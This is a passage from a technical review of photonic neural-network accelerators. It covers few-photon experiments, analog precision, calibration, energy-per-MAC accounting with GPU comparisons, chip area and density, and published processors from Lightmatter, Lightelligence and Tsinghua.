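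Their calculation assumes perfect detectors and counts only the energy of the light. Realistic losses would raise the requirement by up to about tenfold. Their estimate for the electronics is far higher, at a few picojoules per neuron in near-term hardware. Spread over 1,000 inputs, that is a few femtojoules per MAC, more than 10,000 times the quantum limit.

### Experiments with few photons

Wang, Ma and colleagues tested the prediction with a smartphone screen as the light source. Each pixel's brightness represented an input, and a liquid-crystal panel in front of the screen transmitted a fraction of the pixel's light set by the weight. A lens focused the light from all the pixels onto one detector. The system could perform 505,521 multiplications at once.

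At 0.001 photons per multiplication, about 500 photons reached the detector and the error in the sum was about 6%, mostly from shot noise. The error fell as the light increased, then levelled off at 0.2% at about 2 photons per multiplication. At that level about a million photons reached the detector, and their shot noise would be only 0.1%, so most of the remaining error was systematic. Wang, Ma and colleagues suspect it came from imperfect focusing and crosstalk between the panel's pixels.

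They then ran a network that recognizes handwritten digits. At 3.2 photons per multiplication it was about 99% accurate, the same as on a digital computer, and at 0.64 photons it was still over 90% accurate. Even at that level, each output of the first layer received about 500 photons, because it summed 784 products. The test used only 130 images, so one mistake changes the accuracy by almost a percentage point.

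The energy figures include only light that reached the detector. Filters dimmed the screen to get so few photons, and the liquid-crystal panel blocked about half of the light. The figures also exclude the energy used by the screen, the panel, the detector's electronics and the computer that applied the activation functions. For a complete future system, Wang, Ma and colleagues project about 1 femtojoule per MAC including memory, about 4,000 times the light energy at 0.64 photons.

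Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation*, used so little light that each neuron in the hidden layer received about one photon per reading. The detector's output is binary, and it clicks with probability 1 − e^(−λ) when the average number of photons is λ. The network used these random clicks as its activation function and added up five readings for each neuron.

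The network classified handwritten digits with 98.0% accuracy using 0.038 photons per MAC, and with 92.0% accuracy using 0.013. Most of this light went to the output layer, which has to give a reliable answer. In the more accurate version, the hidden layer performed nearly 99% of the MACs but used only 1,044 of the roughly 12,000 photons per image. Larger networks would use a smaller share of their light in the output layer.

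These figures again leave out the electronics. Ma, Wang and colleagues note that earlier work found electronics dominate energy use once the light is down to about one photon per MAC, and they leave open how much a further reduction would save. When electronics dominate, cutting the light by another factor of 100 hardly changes total energy use.

### Analog bits and digital formats

Analog optics usually achieves 4 to 8 effective bits, the range Gong and colleagues give for most photonic accelerators. *Omni-Photonic Base Station* (2026) puts interferometer meshes at 6 to 8 bits and diffractive networks at 4 to 6. Tsakyridis and colleagues consider this precision suitable for inference, since many networks work nearly as well with 4 to 8 bits as with more, and some work with 1 or 2.

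Electronic chips have also moved toward lower precision. Many run inference with 8-bit numbers, and some recent ones also support 4-bit numbers. But an 8-bit digital format is not equivalent to 8 effective bits in an optical result.

An optical array has noise in the sum, whereas a digital chip rounds its inputs and weights to 8 bits and then typically adds up the products at 16 or 32 bits, so little further error enters the sum.

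The formats also cover different ranges. Digital chips often use floating-point numbers, which store a scale factor (the exponent) with each value. One common 8-bit format represents numbers from about 0.002 to 448, with a rounding error of at most about 6% over most of that range. An optical signal with 8 effective bits has the same absolute error at every strength, and its smallest distinguishable step is 1/256 of the largest value, so small numbers lose most of their precision.

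This is a particular problem for large language models, in which a few activations are often much larger than the rest. If one value is 60 times as large as the others and the hardware scales its range to fit that value, the others have only about four distinguishable levels, or 2 bits. On digital chips, large language models generally tolerate 8-bit weights and activations well if the software handles these outliers separately. Many also work with 4-bit weights, but 4-bit activations usually need more careful scaling. These results do not show that the same models would tolerate 4 effective bits in every optical sum.

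Gong and colleagues reduce the range problem by giving each block of numbers a shared exponent. The optics then multiply only the remaining digits. A large outlier still affects the other values in its block, but not those in other blocks.

The direct evidence from optical hardware comes from much smaller models. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* tested a four-layer language model that sorts news articles into four categories. The model was 90.5% accurate when the optical chip computed its matrix products and 93.0% accurate with electronics alone. Electronics still computed softmax and normalization in the optical version.

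### Calibration, training and splitting numbers

Operators can calibrate photonic hardware by measuring how each component responds and adjusting its settings. For microrings, *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) models fabrication variation as a relative error of about 0.8 in each weight before calibration, which makes the weights almost meaningless, and 0.05 to 0.1 afterwards. Slow drift and fast noise from the laser and readout remain after calibration.

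Calibrating and stabilizing photonic hardware takes measurement time and extra equipment. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* had to calibrate all 256 channels separately, and *GHz spiking neuromorphic photonic chip with in-situ training* used a cooler to stabilize the chip's temperature. Because the hardware drifts, at least part of the calibration must be repeated. *Light-Bound Transformers* combines a one-time permanent adjustment with periodic electrical tuning.

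*LCAP* (2026) describes a method meant to reduce the work of correcting errors in each new chip. In simulation, the method learns how errors tend to vary across a group of chips, then estimates the corrections for a new chip from a few test measurements. This moves much of the work to the earlier group of 80 chips, 40 of which are tuned individually for 300 steps each.

*Noise-aware training.* A network can learn to tolerate errors if it encounters them during training. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained a network with activations rounded to 4 bits and weights rounded to 5, and shifted, rotated and blurred the input images to imitate misaligned optics. The trained network then ran on the optical hardware without further adjustment. This method treats noise as a small disturbance, but at one photon per neuron the noise is not small. Ma, Wang and colleagues therefore simulated the random detector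 clicks when calculating the network's output, and used the average click probability when calculating how to change the weights.

The additional training would be expensive for a large language model. Training for general noise produces weights that can run on many chips. Training on measurements from one chip also corrects that chip's particular errors, but the resulting weights may not suit other chips. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) proposes such training to correct slow drift during use, on a chip that nobody has built yet. Each estimate of how to change the weights would take two extra runs of the network.

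*Splitting numbers.* Gong and colleagues divide each number into pieces with fewer bits, multiply the pieces optically and combine the results digitally. With two 4-bit halves for each 8-bit number, a = 16a₁ + a₀ and b = 16b₁ + b₀, the product is

ab = 256a₁b₁ + 16(a₁b₀ + a₀b₁) + a₀b₀

Splitting each number into two pieces takes four optical multiplications instead of one, done either in successive passes or on four sets of hardware. With k pieces per number, it takes k² multiplications. Averaging repeated runs requires far more computation, because improving a result from 4 to 8 effective bits would take 256 runs, and it would reduce only random noise.

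However, splitting does not make the result exact. The product of two 4-bit numbers can be as large as 225, so finding the exact integer takes at least 8 effective bits at the detector, and summing many products before the readout takes more. Gong and colleagues' prototype was off by 0.61 on average even when it multiplied 3-bit numbers, whose products go up to 49. They report relative errors below 1% for sums of products, which is accurate enough for many networks but not for every high-precision calculation.

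### Differences between runs and between chips

Two runs of the same computation on the same chip differ by at least the random noise. For a full-strength signal that shot noise limits to 8 bits, each result has a standard deviation of 0.4%, so two runs typically differ by about 0.55%. Anyone who checks an optical computation by repeating it therefore has to allow a tolerance.

Small differences usually leave a classification unchanged, because one category scores well above the others. A language model is more sensitive because it generates text one token at a time. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, noise can change which one the model chooses, and all the text that follows may then be different.

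In the experiment by Ma, Wang and colleagues, accuracy varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points at the higher light level and 2.3 at the lower. In their simulations with 10,000 test images, the standard deviation was only about 0.1 points. The answers for individual images can still change between runs when the average accuracy is stable.

Drift adds to the difference between runs that are far apart in time. In *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*, the output error had a standard deviation of 0.05% over two hours. *Omni-Photonic Base Station* gives a much larger range for interferometer meshes, whose precision may change by 1 or 2 bits with operating conditions, enough to make errors two to four times as large.

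Estimates of how much two copies of a chip differ come largely from models of fabrication. Fischer and colleagues note that weights trained on a computer model of a device usually need calibration on the specific device that will run them, so the same settings can't be expected to give the same matrix on two chips. If each chip has the weight errors that *Light-Bound Transformers* assumes remain after calibration, and the errors are independent, corresponding weights on two copies would typically differ by 7% to 14%. The weight errors measured in *GHz spiking neuromorphic photonic chip with in-situ training* were much smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.00335, so two copies calibrated that well would typically differ by about 0.005 in each weight.

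## Conversion, memory and size

The electronics in a photonic accelerator often use more energy than the light, so a fair comparison with an electronic chip should include the memory, conversion and control circuits as well as the optics. It should also include the hardware's area.

### Energy per MAC, term by term

The energy formula from Tsakyridis and colleagues in the first section describes an array whose weights are already in place. Adding memory and weight loading gives, for an array with N inputs and M outputs,

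energy per MAC = E_in/M + E_out/N + E_load/B + E_laser + E_memory + E_control

E_in is the energy to convert one input into light. That light divides among M outputs, so each conversion is used in M MACs. E_out is the energy to convert one result back into a digital number, and each result is the sum of N products. E_load is the energy to load one weight, which is used for all B input vectors in the batch. The last three terms are the energy per MAC for the laser, the memory and the control circuits, including the circuits that hold the weights.

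Suppose every conversion and every weight load uses 1 picojoule, or 1,000 femtojoules. In a square array with N = 64, conversion uses 1,000/64 + 1,000/64, or about 31 femtojoules per MAC. With N = 256, it uses about 8. A larger array does not reduce the energy for weight loading, which adds 1,000 femtojoules per MAC at a batch size of 1 and about 16 at a batch size of 64.

One picojoule per conversion is optimistic for current converters. *Green Light* (2026), which simulates photonic accelerators for devices outside data centres, lists a 30-milliwatt analog-to-digital converter that uses 3 picojoules per conversion at 10 billion samples a second. It also lists a 50-milliwatt digital-to-analog converter, which uses about 3.6 picojoules per conversion if it converts a new value every 0.0714 nanoseconds.

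*Optical Transformers* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2023) estimates the energy needed to run language models optically. It assumes higher conversion energies, 10 picojoules for an input and 3.17 for an output. It also counts 2.4 picojoules for the amplifier behind each detector and 2.4 to read or write each 8-bit value in on-chip memory. One input and one output together then take about 20.4 picojoules, ten times as much as in the example. On the same figures, loading a weight takes about 18 picojoules, 8 to read it from off-chip memory and 10 to convert it.

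| Array and component costs | Batch of 1 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 64, 1 pJ each | 1,031 fJ | 47 fJ | 32 fJ |
| N = 256, 1 pJ each | 1,008 fJ | 23 fJ | 9 fJ |
| N = 64, costs from Anderson and colleagues | 18,300 fJ | 600 fJ | 336 fJ |
| N = 256, costs from Anderson and colleagues | 18,100 fJ | 361 fJ | 98 fJ |

*LightCode* cites a much lower figure, 25 to 80 femtojoules per sample for a pair of 8-bit converters, although its simulation uses the converter figures from Anderson and colleagues. The lower figure is probably the energy per conversion step, a common way to rate converters. An 8-bit conversion has 256 steps, so the total would be between 6 and 20 picojoules.

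Converters also use much more energy at higher precision. In the model that Zhu and colleagues use, each additional bit doubles the energy, so an 8-bit converter uses 16 times as much as a 4-bit one. *SKYLIGHT* (2026), which proposes a photonic processor with phase-change weights, uses a formula that gives a factor of about 9 for the same comparison. In both models, the laser power also doubles with each additional output bit.

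The table leaves out the laser and the control circuits, which can use more energy than the converters. If each of 64 inputs needs 10 milliwatts of light from a laser that is 9% efficient, the laser draws 7.1 watts. At 10 billion inputs a second, that adds 174 femtojoules to every MAC. A heater that draws 1.3 milliwatts to hold each weight adds another 130 femtojoules. Both figures assume that the array never waits for data or new weights.

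### What an electronic chip uses

Published specifications give a baseline for electronic chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, the B200, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, draws 1,200 watts and performs 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit floating-point numbers. Since one MAC counts as two operations, the energy per MAC is

1,200 W ÷ (2.25 × 10¹⁵ MACs per second) = 0.53 picojoules

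A complete server uses more, because it also contains ordinary processors, network links and fans. NVIDIA (2026) lists a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts and 36 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for a server with eight B200s, or 0.79 picojoules per MAC. NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPUs are more efficient. It describes a 100-megawatt facility with 40,000 of them that performs 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or 0.29 picojoules per MAC for the entire facility.

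These figures use the dense rate, at which the chip performs every multiplication. Vendors also publish a sparse rate, usually twice as high, which applies when half of the weights are zero and the chip can skip them. The number format matters even more. NVIDIA's preliminary specifications for a Rubin GPU list 17,500 trillion operations a second for 8-bit floating-point numbers but only 250 trillion for 8-bit integers. Comparing a photonic chip's speed with the integer rate would make the GPU look 70 times slower than it is with 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format its designers favoured.

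At 1 picojoule per conversion and per weight load, the 64-input array at a batch of 64 needed 47 femtojoules per MAC for these operations. The B200 server uses about 17 times as much energy per MAC, and the Rubin facility about six times as much. The laser and heaters from the previous example raise the array's total to 351 femtojoules per MAC, which is more than the Rubin facility uses, even without counting memory or cooling. Weights that need almost no holding power would reduce the total to about 221 femtojoules.

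With the component energies from Anderson and colleagues, the 64-input array could not match the Rubin facility's energy efficiency at any batch size, because conversion alone takes 318 femtojoules per MAC. The 256-input array would need a batch size of about 88 to match it, again without counting the laser and control circuits.

Peak specifications make both kinds of hardware look better than they are in use, since few real systems run at full speed all the time. *Performance Tradeoffs of General-Purpose Digital Hardware and Application-Specific Analog Hardware* (Natalino, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that a GPU can switch off blocks of circuits when demand falls, so its efficiency changes little. Current photonic devices can save power mainly by slowing their clock, which makes every request take longer. Switching off some wavelengths could eventually give them similar flexibility.

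### Generating text one token at a time

A language model first reads the whole prompt, multiplying each weight matrix by the vectors for all the tokens at once. It then generates the answer one token at a time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* explains that arithmetic speed limits the first phase and memory limits the second, because the chip has to read each weight again for each new token and uses it only once per read.

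The review uses a standard model, called the roofline model, to describe the limit:

operations per second = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

A Rubin GPU can read 22 terabytes a second from its memory. To reach its peak 8-bit speed, it must perform about 800 operations on every byte it reads. When it generates text for a single user with 8-bit weights, each byte holds one weight and is used in one multiply-accumulate (MAC), which counts as two operations. The GPU therefore runs at about 0.25% of its peak speed.

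For a model with 70 billion weights, reading the weights takes 70 GB ÷ 22 TB/s, or about 3.2 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic takes only 8 microseconds. A photonic accelerator with the same memory would also need about 3.2 milliseconds, even if its optics took no time.

Arithmetic has improved faster than memory, so the imbalance between them has grown. According to *PAT* (2025), which describes software for speeding up text generation, the number of operations a GPU has to perform per byte rose from 139 for NVIDIA's older V100 to 312 for the B200, probably at 16-bit precision. A photonic processor with faster arithmetic but the same memory would make the imbalance worse.

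Serving many users at once helps because the hardware can then use each weight it reads for every user's next token. With a batch of about 400, the Rubin GPU would do enough arithmetic on each weight to stay busy. But the model also stores keys and values for the earlier tokens of each conversation in a key-value cache, which attention has to read again for every new token. Each user has a separate cache, so a larger batch means more data to read.

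*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives the size of this cache for Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At 16-bit precision, the cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes for about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for about 128,000. For 64 users with 4,000 tokens each, the caches take up about 86 gigabytes, more than the model's 8-bit weights. With 128,000 tokens each, they take up 2.7 terabytes, more than nine times the memory of a Rubin GPU.

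Memory also takes most of the energy. *LightCode* assumes 1 picojoule per bit, so reading an 8-bit weight takes 8 picojoules, about 28 times the Rubin facility's energy per MAC at full speed. For a single user, reading 70 billion weights takes 0.56 joules per token, while the arithmetic takes at most 0.02 joules at the facility's peak efficiency. On these assumptions, replacing the arithmetic with optics that used no energy would save less than 4%. The review cites older measurements of 20 to 41 picojoules per bit for off-chip memory, which would make the saving even smaller.

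Keeping the whole model in optical arrays would avoid reading weights from memory, but would require the roughly one million arrays calculated earlier. Some electronic chips already do something similar by holding weights in fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits. Besides memory bandwidth and capacity, *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits of text generation, lists delays in synchronizing chips as a main bottleneck. Optical links between chips might reduce those delays, but they would help GPUs just as much.

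Photonic arithmetic is therefore better suited to reading prompts, the only phase that *LightCode* simulated.

### Why the estimates disagree

Published estimates of the energy advantage of optical hardware over electronic chips range from modest to several thousand times. The largest come from Anderson and colleagues, who projected that optical hardware could use 100 times less energy than a GPU for the largest language models of 2023, with about 500 billion parameters, and more than 8,000 times less for hypothetical models with 4 quadrillion parameters.

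Most of this advantage comes from the size of the array. To use 100 times less energy, the system has to multiply by a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix every 0.1 nanoseconds. Dividing the estimated 20.4 picojoules per input and output by 10,000 gives about 2 femtojoules per MAC, roughly 150 times less than the 300 femtojoules assumed for a GPU. For a 64 × 64 matrix, the same calculation gives 318 femtojoules, so the advantage disappears.

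Anderson and colleagues credit the idea that larger arrays use less energy per MAC to earlier work, including papers by Hamerly and colleagues in 2019 and by Nahmias and others in 2020. Dushaq and colleagues still cite system-level models in which the optical advantage grows with the size of the neural network. This holds only if the arrays grow too, because dividing a larger network into more tiles of the same size does not lower the energy per MAC.

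The estimate also assumes that the system loads each weight once and keeps it in place. Anderson and colleagues calculate that a single feed-forward layer of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, would need 61 optical units holding 10 million weights each. The whole model would need about 17,500 units. They also found that when a system loads the model in parts, the advantage shrinks once there are too many parts, mainly because the inputs have to enter the optics again for each part.

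Their component energy figures imply that whether a photonic system uses less energy than a GPU depends on the task. If a system with N = 10,000 had to reload its weights, loading would add 18 picojoules per MAC for a single token but only about 9 femtojoules for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. The system would use nearly 30 times less energy than the assumed GPU to read the prompt, but about twice as much to generate one token, even though the GPU also has to spend 8 picojoules reading each weight.

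Their figure for the energy needed to hold the weights appears to contain an arithmetic error. A panel that draws 2 watts and holds 10 million weights, with 10 billion inputs a second, uses 0.02 femtojoules per MAC, but they give 0.002. The difference hardly affects the 100-fold estimate, but it matters for the 8,000-fold one, which allows only 0.0375 femtojoules per MAC for the entire system.

The most optimistic projection, an advantage of more than 100,000 times, assumes memory that uses less energy and language models that work at 4-bit precision. In the same study's simulations, a model with 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs performed about as well as one at higher precision. Reducing the outputs to 5 bits raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, from about 3.0 to 3.4. The model had been trained for 8 bits, so training for lower precision might reduce the gap.

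The study's experiment tested accuracy and did not measure the energy use of a complete system. Anderson and colleagues sampled about 10,000 dot products from several parts of a language model with 124 million parameters and ran them one at a time on an optical bench. For the feed-forward layers, they used only the 400 largest weights in each dot product. The results supported their simulation of optical errors, but the bench was much smaller and slower than the system whose energy use they estimated.

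| Source | Estimate | Optical system | Electronic baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 100 to more than 8,000 times less energy | N of 10,000 or more; weights loaded once | 300 fJ per MAC |
| *LightCode* | up to 50% less energy when reading a prompt | 40 fJ per MAC, plus conversion and memory | 70 fJ per MAC, plus memory |
| Zhu and colleagues | better efficiency than a B200, for one design | eight 8 × 8 cores, 12 wavelengths | NVIDIA GPUs |
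| *SKYLIGHT* | 84 fJ per MAC | phase-change weights; 20% efficient laser | GPUs and other photonic designs |

*LightCode* reports a much smaller saving, partly because it assumes a more efficient GPU. It assigns the GPU 70 femtojoules per MAC for arithmetic and counts memory separately, while the B200's published specifications imply 530 for the whole chip. The photonic unit it assumes, at 40 femtojoules per MAC, is also not much better than the GPU. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters reading 400 tokens, the simulated system used 0.22 joules, slightly less than half of it in the photonic unit.

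Zhu and colleagues simulated three photonic designs under the same conditions and included converters, memory and lasers. The most efficient design, a crossbar that receives both sets of numbers through fast modulators, used less energy per operation than a B200. Interferometer meshes and microring weight banks had large overheads from conversion, data movement and control. Anderson and colleagues trace microring weight banks to work by Tait and others in 2015.

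The simulated task, however, was only to multiply a batch of four vectors by a 512 × 1,024 matrix, which takes up about half a megabyte at 8 bits and could easily stay on the chip. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model whose weights have to come from off-chip memory. The crossbar was also small. If each core performs 8 × 8 × 12 MACs per cycle at 5 GHz, the eight cores together perform about 61 trillion operations a second, or 1.4% of the B200's rate.

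*SKYLIGHT* estimates 342 trillion operations a second at 23.7 trillion per joule, or 84 femtojoules per MAC, which would be about six times as efficient as a B200. It counts the energy of writing phase-change weights only when the weights change, which is reasonable for a model that fits in the array. If a large language model had to reload the array for every token, writing the weights would add energy to every calculation and would also be slow. The laser in *SKYLIGHT* is more than twice as efficient as the 9% assumed in the earlier example.

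The choice of electronic baseline alone can change the result by a factor of more than ten. *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (2025) puts a digital MAC at around a picojoule, while Tsakyridis and colleagues use 46 femtojoules. The lower figure covers only the arithmetic, so comparing it with a complete photonic system favours electronics. Comparing a complete GPU with only the optical part of a photonic system favours photonics.

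Fabricated chips have been less efficient than most projections suggest. *LightCode* cites a survey of more than 20 chip designs in which a typical interferometer mesh used 0.3 to 3 picojoules per MAC, no better than the GPU figures above. Natalino and colleagues found reports of analog devices, both electronic and photonic, that were 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as GPUs. But they caution that several of these results came from small or partial demonstrations, or from projections.

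### Size and compute density

Optical components cannot shrink as far as transistors because light spreads out of structures much narrower than half its wavelength in the material. At a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, half a wavelength in silicon is about 0.22 micrometres. Waveguides are already close to this limit. Most other components are much larger because light has to travel some distance before a small change in refractive index has enough effect.

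Zhu and colleagues put modern electronic chips at around 10 billion transistors per square centimetre. At that density, a square 100 micrometres on each side holds about a million transistors. In an optical array with a pitch of 100 micrometres, meaning the distance from one element to the next, it holds a single weight. A 256 × 256 array then covers

65,536 × (0.1 mm)² = 655 mm²

This is close to the largest chip that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 26 × 33 millimetres. It would also have far more than the thousands of components that Tsakyridis and colleagues described in 2023 as typical of a large silicon photonic chip.

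A pitch of 100 micrometres is realistic for many components but not a fixed limit. The analog photodetector in *Green Light* measures 180 × 66 micrometres. Microrings can be smaller, and at the density the PRISM proposal assumes, 65,536 of them would cover about 200 square millimetres. Interferometers can be much longer. If each took up a strip of 950 × 100 micrometres, the same number would cover more than 6,000 square millimetres.

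Compute density is the number of operations per second per square millimetre. If every element performs one MAC per cycle, it equals 2R/p², where R is the number of inputs per second and p is the pitch. At 10 billion inputs per second and a pitch of 0.1 millimetres, this is 2 trillion operations per second per square millimetre. The density does not depend on N, so an array's area grows in proportion to its throughput.

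The B200 consists of two chips, each about as large as one exposure allows. Together they cover at most about 1,700 square millimetres, so they perform at least 2.6 trillion operations per second per square millimetre. The optical array performs slightly fewer per square millimetre, even though its figure leaves out converters, memory and the laser. The whole 256 × 256 array would perform 1,311 trillion operations per second, so matching a B200 would take about 3.4 arrays and matching a Rubin GPU about 13.

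Converters add little area if the system can share them. At the sizes given in *Green Light*, 256 digital-to-analog converters for the inputs take up about 3 square millimetres, and 256 fast analog-to-digital converters for the outputs take up about 26. But giving every weight its own converter would take 721 square millimetres, more than the optical array. Zhu and colleagues describe a circuit in which a capacitor beside each microring stores the ring's voltage, so one set of converters can serve one row after another. For an N-by-N array, this reduces the number of converters for the weights from N² to N, but loading the array takes N steps.

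### More arithmetic from the same area

Zhu and colleagues argue that component density is a poor measure of a photonic chip's throughput, because many light signals can pass through the same component at once. For example, using 12 wavelengths to carry 12 input vectors through one set of weights would raise the throughput of the 100-micrometre array from 2 trillion to 24 trillion operations per second per square millimetre.

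But each wavelength needs its own modulators, detectors and converters. With 12 wavelengths, the 256-input array would have 3,072 input and 3,072 output converters. At the sizes and powers in *Green Light*, these would take up about 350 square millimetres and draw about 246 watts. The array would also take in 31 terabytes of 8-bit inputs a second, more than a Rubin GPU can read from its main memory. Per MAC, the conversion energy stays the same, but the energy for loading and holding weights falls because each weight serves 12 vectors at once.

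Some designs, such as microring banks, cannot use wavelengths in this way because they already use a different one for each input. Interferometers work slightly differently at each wavelength, so the same settings give slightly different matrices. Silicon's power limit of around 100 milliwatts applies to the total light in a waveguide, so 12 wavelengths can carry only about 8 milliwatts each. *LightCode* found that the benefit of sending more signals at once levelled off in simulation, probably because the signals had to share an operand and the photonic unit was often waiting for data.

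Time multiplexing reuses the same components for different parts of a calculation. In the crossbar that Zhu and colleagues simulated, N weights and N inputs enter as light in each cycle and meet at N² detectors. Each detector accumulates one output over many cycles. The system therefore performs N² MACs for every 2N conversions into light, and needs to read the detectors only at the end of the sum. At 1 picojoule per conversion, an 8 × 8 crossbar needs about 250 femtojoules per MAC, and a 64 × 64 one needs about 31.

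The crossbar needs no separate step for loading weights, but it uses each converted weight for only N input vectors. A batch smaller than N leaves some detectors idle. With a single input vector, each weight is again used for only one MAC, so the conversion energy returns to the full 1 picojoule per MAC. The weights also have to come from memory continuously, so the design depends on memory bandwidth as much as a GPU does.

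Free-space optics can fit more weights into a given area because each pixel of a panel can hold one weight. A panel of 10 million pixels, each 4 micrometres wide, would cover about 160 square millimetres. The same number of weights on a chip with a pitch of 100 micrometres would cover 100,000 square millimetres. The lenses and the gaps between panels add depth, which a measure of operations per square millimetre does not include.

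In practice, a panel may hold fewer weights than it has pixels. Anderson and colleagues found that neighbouring pixels interfered with each other, so they used 3 × 3 pixels for each weight. At that rate, a 10-megapixel panel would hold about 1.1 million weights, enough for an array with N of about 1,050. Their panel also let through at least 2% of the light at its darkest setting and could not represent negative numbers, so each signed product needed four passes.

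Their energy estimate assumes such a panel and modulators that supply 10 billion inputs a second, far more than the display in their experiment could. They write that existing components could reach the projected efficiency, but that building one system that is large, fast and efficient remains an open challenge.

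## Photonic processors built so far

Photonic processors range from chips with a handful of inputs to servers that, according to their maker, run large language models. Nearly all the published results come from the people who built the hardware. Peer reviewers check how researchers describe and analyse their measurements but rarely test the device, and company announcements are not peer reviewed. There does not yet appear to be a public test of any of the systems below in which an outside laboratory ran its own workloads and measured the power of the whole system.

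### Small networks computed mostly in light

An early MIT chip could multiply matrices optically but needed a digital processor for the activation functions. MIT's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes a single-chip successor, reported in *Nature Photonics* in 2024, that keeps the signal optical through three network layers.

*Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training*, a 2022 preprint by Bandyopadhyay, Sludds and colleagues, describes a chip in which each layer has six inputs and a mesh of 15 interferometers adjusted by heaters. Between layers, each channel sends some of its light to a photodiode, whose current changes the resonance of a microring that the rest of the light passes through. This activation function relies on electrons, but the chip needs no amplifier or digital converter between layers.

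The chip has 132 adjustable parameters. It identified spoken vowels from six frequency measurements with 92.7% accuracy on 294 test samples, matching the accuracy of a digital network with the same number of weights.

The 435-picosecond latency is an estimate of how long light takes to cross the chip. Loading a new input takes much longer, because heaters set the inputs as well as the weights. The activation rings may also need more time, since the charge carriers in them last about a nanosecond.

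Bandyopadhyay and colleagues estimate that the chip uses 9.8 picojoules per operation, or 11.7 with efficient driver electronics included. The second figure equals 23.4 picojoules per MAC, about 44 times what the B200 uses. The heaters use most of the photonic chip's energy.

The light loses 10 dB between the fibre and the detectors, which is low for a path through 91 layers of components. The loss is low partly because the meshes are small and partly because the chip omits the attenuators a general matrix needs. Without them, each mesh can only perform rotations.

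Bandyopadhyay and colleagues project 14 femtojoules per operation for a version with 256 neurons per layer. But they measured a loss of 0.22 dB per interferometer, and at that rate light passing through three 256-input meshes would lose 169 dB. The projection therefore depends on interferometers with far lower loss or on amplifiers. It also depends on phase shifters that use much less power.

*LightIN*, a programmable chip reported in 2026, is similarly small. It multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 6.22 effective bits of precision and classified iris flowers with 93.33% accuracy.

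The University of Sydney's chip computes with patterned structures tens of micrometres wide. Manufacturers' Monthly reports that it classified more than 10,000 biomedical images with 90% to 99% accuracy across simulations and physical tests. The chip computes in picoseconds, the time light takes to cross the structures, according to Laser Focus World's *Photons power AI chip, calculations at speed of light* (2026).

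In the underlying preprint, *Inverse-designed nanophotonic neural network accelerators for ultra-compact optical computing*, Sved, Song and colleagues (2025) more modestly describe the image classification as numerical experiments, with 10 inputs for handwritten digits and 15 for medical images. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so a computer has to condense it before the chip can process it. An optimization algorithm chooses the shape of each structure, and that shape permanently sets the weights. The University of Sydney (2026) describes larger networks as the next step.

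*Tsinghua University's chips.* Chen, Nazhamaiti and colleagues combined a diffractive plate with an analog electronic chip (*All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks*, 2023). The plate extracts features from an image, and the electronic chip classifies the image from the resulting photocurrents without first digitizing them. The system took 72 nanoseconds per image and was 85.5% accurate on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

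Chen and colleagues report 4.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as many as a B200, and attribute more than 99% of them to the optics. That is about 330 million operations per image. Almost all of them are connections between points on the plate and points on the detector, and the plate has far too few settings to set each connection independently. The count is therefore a poor measure of how large a neural network the system can run.

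The 160 TOPS/W figure in the first section comes from Taichi, a later Tsinghua chip that combines diffraction with interferometers. Its developers reported 91.89% accuracy on handwritten characters from 1,623 categories.

### Lightmatter and Lightelligence

In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on two much larger processors, one from the American company Lightmatter and one from Lightelligence. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) write in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* that both processors multiply with light but add the products electronically.

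Lightelligence's processor, PACE, has a 64 × 64 array with more than 16,000 photonic components, bonded to an electronic control chip. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports a latency of 3 nanoseconds per cycle and an average precision of 7.61 bits. Liu, Hua and colleagues work for Lightelligence, whose Chinese name is Xizhi Technology. Maintaining that precision requires both a cooler and lookup tables that correct the voltages.

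PACE was used mainly to solve Ising problems, not for neural network inference. These problems ask for the best arrangement of many two-valued variables that influence one another. The processor repeatedly multiplies by the same matrix, and each step depends on the previous one. Some noise helps the search escape poor solutions, so the system adjusts the noise deliberately. Liu and colleagues report that PACE found solutions about 100 times as fast as commercial GPUs. GPUs are at a disadvantage here because they work best on large batches, and a small problem solved in sequence leaves most of a GPU idle.

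Lightmatter's processor ran standard neural networks. It contains four 128 × 128 arrays, which together perform 131,072 operations per cycle. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) gives its speed as 65.5 trillion operations a second, which implies 500 million cycles a second. That is a twentieth of the 10 billion assumed in earlier examples, even though optical modulators can run faster.

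Lightmatter's processor draws 78 watts of electrical power and uses 1.6 watts of light. Together, these come to 2.4 picojoules per MAC, about 4.6 times the B200's figure for 8-bit numbers. If the 78 watts exclude the laser's electricity, a 20% efficient laser would add 8 watts to them, bringing the total to 2.6 picojoules per MAC. The comparison with the B200 is rough because Lightmatter uses a 16-bit format in which blocks of numbers share an exponent, and its control chips use an older 12-nanometre process.

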